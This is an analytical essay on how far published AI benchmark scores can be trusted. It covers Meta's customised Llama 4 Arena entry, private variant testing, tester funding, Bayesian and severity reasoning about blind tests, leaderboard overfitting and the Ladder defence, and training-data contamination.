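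heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters (full statement in Willison, 2025). Meta denied training Llama 4 on test sets. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

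### Twenty-seven private entries

On Chatbot Arena, a company could test several unreleased models under false names, see the scores, and put only its favourite on the public leaderboard. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4.

The researchers combined several sources covering two million votes and 243 models. To find the private entries, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, along with the anonymous models' replies about their identity. They traced 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories. Including Meta's entries on a separate leaderboard for images would raise its total to 43.

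How much a company gains from this is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests many versions and keeps the one with the highest score. Their paper reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain in such a simulation depends on how much the versions vary, and that the researchers had picked that number themselves. This is a fair objection to both figures.

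The researchers also tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small model from the company Cohere, without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. LMArena's better argument was that the advantage is small and temporary. It calculated that a company testing 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

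LMArena's figure is more convincing as an estimate of luck alone. The gap between Cohere's two larger models may partly reflect a real difference between them, which new votes would not remove. Whether that difference gives a company an unfair advantage depends on which version it releases. If it releases the version that voters liked best, private testing has helped it choose a model, which LMArena considers good. If it releases another version, as Meta did, the leaderboard score belongs to a model that customers can't get.

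Private entries also bring in data, because a company whose model takes part in a contest can see what the visitor asked. Cohere collected 5.9 per cent of the site's questions with one model entered and 19.4 per cent with three. Separately, Singh and colleagues trained one model without Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70 per cent Arena data. The first had a win rate of 23.5 per cent and the second 49.9 per cent. LMArena replied that the researchers had measured this on a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. However, results on the fixed set closely track the Arena's rankings, and training on visitors' questions seems likely to help at least somewhat.

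The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMArena had published a policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and said any developer could enter as many as LMArena had room for. But it also promised to "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions at once, which suggests the old policy had left this unclear.

Singh and several of the other researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the project began when Cohere complained that the site was showing one of its models too rarely. They disclosed this in the paper. LMArena had its reputation to protect, so neither side was neutral, but both published numbers that let outsiders check much of the argument.

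### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of private versions, perhaps at three per company. LMArena did neither. In a policy dated 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after its release, if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. It also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard and a list of the models it had retired.

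Arena's rules were stricter by April 2026. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has enough new votes, however many versions the company tried. A company that wants a score before its model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one.

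These rules address lucky scores and substitutions like Meta's, but readers still can't see how many versions a company tried. Arena's most recent policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows a company to test several private versions, with their scores sent only to the company, and to withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Arena will not stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

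### Money, access and the right to publish

There is no evidence in either case that a company's money changed how a tester marked a response. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch still published a score for o3 that was less than half of OpenAI's. By then the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was funding Epoch's evaluation work, according to a March 2025 post on Lightnews. OpenAI's contract did affect what readers knew about the test, because it gave OpenAI the problems and a say over when Epoch could name OpenAI as the funder. The remedy is to name the funder before anyone starts work and to let the tester own the questions.

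A tester with several sources of income can also afford to lose one of them. Epoch AI's public list of donations of $70,000 or more includes $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The list may leave out fees for commissioned work, so it may not show all of Epoch AI's income. Arena has a similar conflict of interest. AI companies pay it for private tests and also compete on its public leaderboard, according to Sacra's investment research note *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*. Sacra treats this as a risk to Arena's reputation but gives no example of a payment that changed a ranking.

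Testers may also accept free computing, since they could not otherwise afford some of the runs. Elon Musk's company xAI paid Epoch and gave it computing credits to test the model Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and stated that "we publish all results regardless of performance". Grok 4 solved only one of the 48 Tier 4 problems, so xAI's support did not lead to a flattering result. The arrangement may even have hurt Grok 4's score. Technical errors interrupted eight of the problems, and Epoch was too rushed to run them again, so it generally marked them wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19 per cent instead of 2. Epoch published the number of errors, so readers can judge how far to trust the score.

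A better-documented problem with early access is that the released version may differ from the one tested. For both o3 and Llama 4, the company tested one version before or at launch and gave customers another, which did worse. A tester can ask for written confirmation that the versions are the same, as Arena now does, but can't check this until the product is out. Retesting the released version is a stronger remedy, and is how Epoch and LMArena found the gaps. A tester could also go easy on a company for fear of losing early access next time. Neither case offers evidence of this, though it would be hard to see from outside.

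A company's power to withhold results distorts outside tests most directly, because it can change a published score even when the tester makes no mistakes. Estimates of this effect on Chatbot Arena scores range from 11 points to about 100, and the lower end is better supported. Epoch's terms with xAI remove this power completely, as long as the company agrees to them before it knows the score.

When a tester appears at the company's launch event, that can also affect how people understand a result. ARC Prize appeared in OpenAI's broadcast announcing o3, though there is no sign that this altered the score. Readers could find the details in ARC Prize's own report, but there was no such report for FrontierMath in December 2024 because Epoch had not yet tested o3.

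## How much more does a blind result tell us than a company's own score?

The answer depends mostly on how often each kind of test gives a good score to a system that does not deserve one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, makes this precise and is easiest to use with odds. A 30 per cent chance that a claim is true equals odds of 3 to 7.

```
new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

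likelihood ratio = chance of this evidence if the claim is true
                   ÷ chance of this evidence if the claim is false
```

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company's new model has a certain capability, and the company then announces a score high enough to suggest it does. The company would have such a score to announce 90 per cent of the time if the model has the capability, and might still have one 30 per cent of the time if it doesn't, through contamination, selective reporting or generous marking. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, which is a probability of 56 per cent.

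Suppose an outside body runs a blind test instead. A capable model still passes 90 per cent of the time, but an incapable one passes only 3 per cent of the time. A capable model is therefore 30 times as likely to pass, so after a pass the odds that the model is capable are 90 to 7, a probability of 93 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | New probability |
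|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own score | 90% | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| The same, but a capable model never fails | 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 59% |
| Blind result | 90% | 3% | 30 | 93% |

Nearly all the benefit of a blind test comes from making it hard for an incapable model to pass. Making the test perfectly fair to capable models adds only 3 points, as the middle row shows.

Nobody has measured how often AI companies announce good scores for models that don't deserve them, so these numbers are only an illustration. The reader's starting point also matters, since someone who had given the claim a 1 per cent chance would reach only 23 per cent after the blind result. Any single test is also limited in how convincing it can be. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the answers leaked and let a weak model pass, the ratio cannot go above 45 (90 ÷ 2), however many tasks the tester adds.

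A blind test can also count against a claim. In this example, a published failure would lower the reader's confidence in the claim from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. Companies seldom announce their own failures, so readers rarely get that kind of evidence from them.

### The best of twenty

Selective reporting can make a company's score much weaker evidence even if every number is accurate. Suppose a company has 20 variants of a model, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent, and tests each on 100 tasks. Luck moves each score up or down by about 5 points (the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 0.05). If the 20 results are independent, the best score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, or about 59 per cent.

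Longer tests leave less room for luck:

| Tasks per variant | Average best score of 20 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 59.3% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.9% |

An outside tester can remove the gain by having the company name its favourite variant, running it once on new tasks, and publishing the result whatever it is. The expected score is then 50 per cent again, because the luck that made this variant the favourite does not carry over.

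A score from a run fixed in advance should change a reader's beliefs much more than the same score from the best of 20 runs. Suppose the company's models truly solve either 60 or 50 per cent of tasks, and the reader gives the higher figure a 30 per cent chance. A run fixed in advance scores 60 or more about 54 per cent of the time if the higher figure is right and 3 per cent of the time if it is wrong. Such a score is therefore 19 times as likely if the higher figure is right, which raises the reader's estimate from 30 to 89 per cent. The best of 20 runs will almost certainly reach 60 if the higher figure is right, but it will also do so 44 per cent of the time if it is wrong. That makes the score only 2.3 times as likely if the higher figure is right, and raises the estimate to 49 per cent. A reader who sees only the headline score cannot tell which method produced it.

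Real variants are rarely independent. They share most of their training and often take the same test, so they tend to get the same tasks right, which reduces the gain from luck. They may also differ in actual ability, which was one point of dispute over private variants on Chatbot Arena.

Small tests and selection may both have affected published results on ARC. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks averaged 65.6 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent for those tested on 100 or more. Many of the much-cited scores above 80 per cent came from fewer than ten tasks. The survey attributes the whole difference to inflation, which is probably too strong. Luck lowers scores as often as it raises them, so small tests inflate the average only if researchers publish the lucky results or pick easier tasks. Researchers may also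 have tried the most expensive systems on fewer tasks, and some of those systems may really have been better.

### How far off can an honest score be?

Even the score from a single run fixed in advance depends partly on luck. When o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC Prize's 100 semi-private tasks, the standard error was √(0.757 × 0.243 / 100), or 4.3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated with the common Wilson method, runs from roughly 66 to 83 per cent. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many tasks.

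This interval treats the 100 tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of questions like them. Asking a model the same 100 questions many times measures its benchmark accuracy very precisely, but the tester might still have happened to pick questions that suit it. NIST compared 22 language models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Somebody choosing a model for new work needs to know its generalized accuracy, so the wider margin is usually the right one.

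Neither margin accounts for tasks that don't represent the work a reader cares about. If a test contains only tidy, self-contained puzzles, adding 10,000 more would narrow the interval without making the result more relevant to messy office work. The margins also leave out errors in answer keys, such as those Epoch AI found in FrontierMath. The total uncertainty is therefore usually larger than the margin of error.

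### How a hidden test wears out

A tester who returns a score also reveals a little about the hidden answers. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a contestant could change one answer at a time and see whether the score went up or down. With 100 questions, the contestant would have the whole answer key after 101 submissions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
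2. Throw away every list that gets less than half the questions right.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Each remaining list is slightly better than chance on the hidden answers, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 100 random lists would be enough to score about 70 per cent on a 100-question test, and 500 lists would be enough to score about 58 per cent on a 4,000-question test. The attacker knows nothing about the subject, so they would get half the answers right on a new test.

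Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public ranking. The attacker's final list did much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. Kaggle protects its final rankings by basing them on a separate set of answers that contestants get no feedback on until the end. It also limits how often contestants can submit.

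Honest contestants can cause a milder version of the same problem. They keep the changes that raise their score, but some of those changes suit only the quirks of that test, which is called overfitting. *ARC Prize 2024* estimates that organisers had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks over four contests. Random guessing fails on ARC's grids, but teams could still have learned from the scores which kinds of program did well on those particular tasks.

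The ARC-AGI-2 organisers adopted the same remedy as Kaggle, with two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, as Land describes. This is a sensible precaution because teams submit many entries. *ARC Prize 2025* reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in that year's contest.

### The Ladder

A second hidden set protects the final ranking but not the scores that everyone sees in the meantime. Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one. It uses error rates, so lower is better, and the organiser chooses a step size, such as 2 percentage points. For each submission, the organiser then does the following:

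1. Calculate the error rate on the hidden answers.
2. Compare it with the contestant's best published error rate. (The first submission has nothing to beat.)
3. If the new rate is lower by more than one step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

For example:

| Submission | Error on the hidden answers | What the contestant sees |
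|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.3% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 30% |
| 4 | 27.6% | 28% |
| 5 | 28.9% | 28% |
| 6 | 25.4% | 26% |

On an ordinary leaderboard, the contestant would learn that submission 3 beat submission 2 by 0.7 points and would build on that improvement, even though it could easily be luck. The Ladder hides the difference because it is smaller than a full step. With steps of 2 points, the published error can fall at most about 50 times, so even a million submissions would reveal little about the answers. The random-list attack mostly fails because few random lists beat the previous best by a full step.

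Blum and Hardt proved limits on how far the best published score can be from the truth. For *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, the worst-case error on an ordinary leaderboard grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), while the Ladder's grows no faster than ∛(log(*k*)/*n*). If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error grows tenfold, while the Ladder's limit rises by only about a quarter. They also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below about √(log(*k*)/*n*), even if contestants choose every submission in advance, because the best of many scores is partly luck.

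A fixed step is hard to choose, so they also designed a version that sets the step itself. This version publishes an improvement only if the new submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. Contestants had overfitted very little in that contest, so the trial shows only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest.

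The Ladder works less well on small tests. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the method that lets contestants overfit badly when there are few hidden answers. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the method and proved a better limit on its error. But on a test of about 100 tasks, any step large enough to hide lucky gains would also hide many real ones, so using new tasks would probably help more than improving the leaderboard.

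### Did reuse ruin the tests of the 2010s?

Overfitting to a leaderboard does happen. In Kaggle's Higgs boson contest, which had nearly 2,000 participants, Lubos Motl's team ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

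Two studies from 2019 suggest that cases like this were unusual. One concerned ImageNet, a test in which programs name the main object in a photograph. Researchers had tuned their programs on the same photographs for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could and using the same source website and labelling instructions. They then ran old and new programs on both tests.

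| Program | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, which began the boom in image recognition in 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| Best program on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every program did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 points. Later programs lost slightly less than earlier ones. Overfitting would have had the opposite effect, because later researchers had more chances to tune their programs to the old test. The best program beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old test and by 28.2 on the new one, and the programs finished in nearly the same order on both.

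Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder. When they chose photographs that more of their workers agreed on, the average score rose by about 14 points, to just above the original level. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated every program's score by the same amount. But the progress was real, even though the scores depended heavily on small choices in how people picked the photographs.

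Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), avoided the problem of harder pictures by using Kaggle's own records. Kaggle usually divides its hidden answers at random into public and private halves. The halves should be equally difficult, so an overfitted program will do better on the public one. The researchers found little sign of this in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point. The largest contest they examined closely had over 35,000 submissions.

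Blum and Hardt had suggested a reason for such results four years earlier. If contestants use the leaderboard only to check whether a new program clearly beats their previous best, they are following the Ladder without knowing it.

This is less reassuring for ARC, whose hidden sets have only 100 or 120 tasks. The five contests with the largest gaps in the detailed part of the Kaggle study either had very small tests or had not divided their answers randomly. Three of them had public or private sets of 90, 100 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. Their study concerns classification contests, so the figure may not apply exactly to ARC, but ARC Prize was right to worry about 10,000 scores on 100 tasks.

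### What changed with language models

Both studies are out of date in one important respect, because the programs they examined learned from fixed collections of examples whose contents researchers knew. Language models learn from much of the internet, where test questions and answers also end up. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that this threatens even the rankings, which had held up well for ImageNet, because a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test".

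Several experiments from 2026 measure how much training on the test questions raises a model's score. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of a set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. Ten copies or fewer made little difference to the models' scores, but at about 100 copies the scores rose sharply. The models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics from it, because when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, they did no better than models trained without them.

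Larger models can apply what they have seen to reworded questions. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and made sure nobody could work out the right one from the question. He gave one copy of a model the answers to half the tasks and another copy the answers to the other half. Seeing the answers raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points from the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and most of the gain usually remained when he reworded the tasks.

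Companies try to remove test questions from their training data, but mostly by searching for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose test problems in different words. They found at least one such item for every problem in the programming test MBPP and for 76 per cent of the problems in another, CodeForces. No standard filter caught more than 6.5 per cent of these rewordings.

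The researchers then trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. At a realistic rate of contamination, this raised scores by 10 to 11 points on the other half, which the models had not seen in any form. Scores on related tests mostly did not improve. The effect varied between tests, but it means a hidden test set may overstate general ability if its tasks closely resemble public ones.

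*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways answers can reach a model. The model may have trained on the tasks themselves, on the documents the testers wrote them from, or on reports of later events that settled the answers. It may have trained on so many tasks of the same pattern that it can solve them without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Or it may find the answers during the test, for example by searching the web. Keeping the tasks private prevents only the first of these. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (July 2026), NIST's new testing programme uses datasets that developers cannot see. It will need other precautions against the remaining four.

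At realistic rates, contamination seems to add roughly 3 to 11 points, though the experiments cover few models and tests. That is too little to explain a jump from 5 to 75 per cent, but easily enough to rank the weaker of two close rivals first. Contamination also makes rapid progress on a public test hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that programming test "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later reported that leading models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Most of that may well be real improvement, but the public score alone can't show how much.

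### Is a prediction better evidence than an explanation?

Philosophers have long argued about a more general version of this question, which is whether a result supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it before anyone had seen it than if scientists fitted the theory to a result they already knew. They call the second case accommodation, and the view that prediction gives stronger support is known as predictivism (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, a paper by Patrick Maher that Cambridge University Press put online in 2023, lists Leibniz, Huygens and Popper as supporters of predictivism and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes as opponents.

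The intuition behind predictivism is strong. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, imagines a psychic who has never met you and correctly predicts your future in a long, precise list. You would start to take her seriously, but not if she had written the same list a year later, after reading your diary. Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus, in *State of the field*, add an argument about honesty. A scientist who pretends to have predicted data she already had seems to be claiming more support for her theory than she is entitled to. That makes sense only if predicting data supports a theory more than accounting for data already in hand.

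The opponents reply that it doesn't matter when anyone obtained the evidence, because a result either fits a theory or doesn't, and Bayes' rule has no term for the date. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and physicists still count this as strong evidence because Einstein had no adjustable number he could use to force the fit. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall argues that the order of theory and evidence doesn't matter in itself, only whether the scientist used the evidence to build the theory.

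The evidence in an AI announcement includes how the company got the score as well as the score itself. In principle, it seems that a reader who knew everything in the training data and every variant the company had tried could judge an old test as reliably as a new one. Blind tests are still useful because outsiders hardly ever know this. If a company submitted its responses before the answers were public, it cannot have fitted its system to them, and outsiders don't have to take that on trust. The submission date stops mattering when outsiders can check the result directly, as with a proof in Lean.

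Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, emphasises the test instead of the date. In her account, a claim has passed a severe test if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. In the example of the twenty variants, suppose the claim is that a model can solve more than half of a set of tasks, and the announced score is 60 per cent. If the model's true rate were only 50 per cent, a single run fixed in advance would have scored lower 97 per cent of the time, so the claim has passed a fairly severe test. The best of 20 runs would have scored lower only 56 per cent of the time, so in that case the claim has passed only a weak test.

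Mayo's approach needs no starting probability, which helps when readers disagree about how plausible a claim was before the test. But it doesn't give the probability that the claim is true. In the example of the twenty variants, it leads to the same conclusion as Bayes' rule about which score to trust. The two methods can lead to different conclusions when the tester hasn't decided in advance how long the test will be.

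Suppose a company keeps adding tasks until its score looks good, stops at 60 right out of 100, and publishes every response. Many Bayesians hold that the responses are the same evidence as if the company had planned 100 tasks, because the likelihood ratio is the same. Mayo would object that someone who can stop whenever they are ahead has a much better chance of ending with a flattering score. Her objection is more useful to an outsider, who usually can't tell whether the company has published everything. DeepMind and Lee Sedol avoided the issue by agreeing to play all five games whatever the score.

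A test can also be severe for one claim and not for another. ARC's hidden tasks were a fairly severe test of whether o3 could solve unfamiliar ARC puzzles, because a model unable to solve them would almost certainly have scored far below 75 per cent. They were a much weaker test of whether o3 could learn unfamiliar skills in general, because a model that was good only at grid puzzles would have scored just as well.
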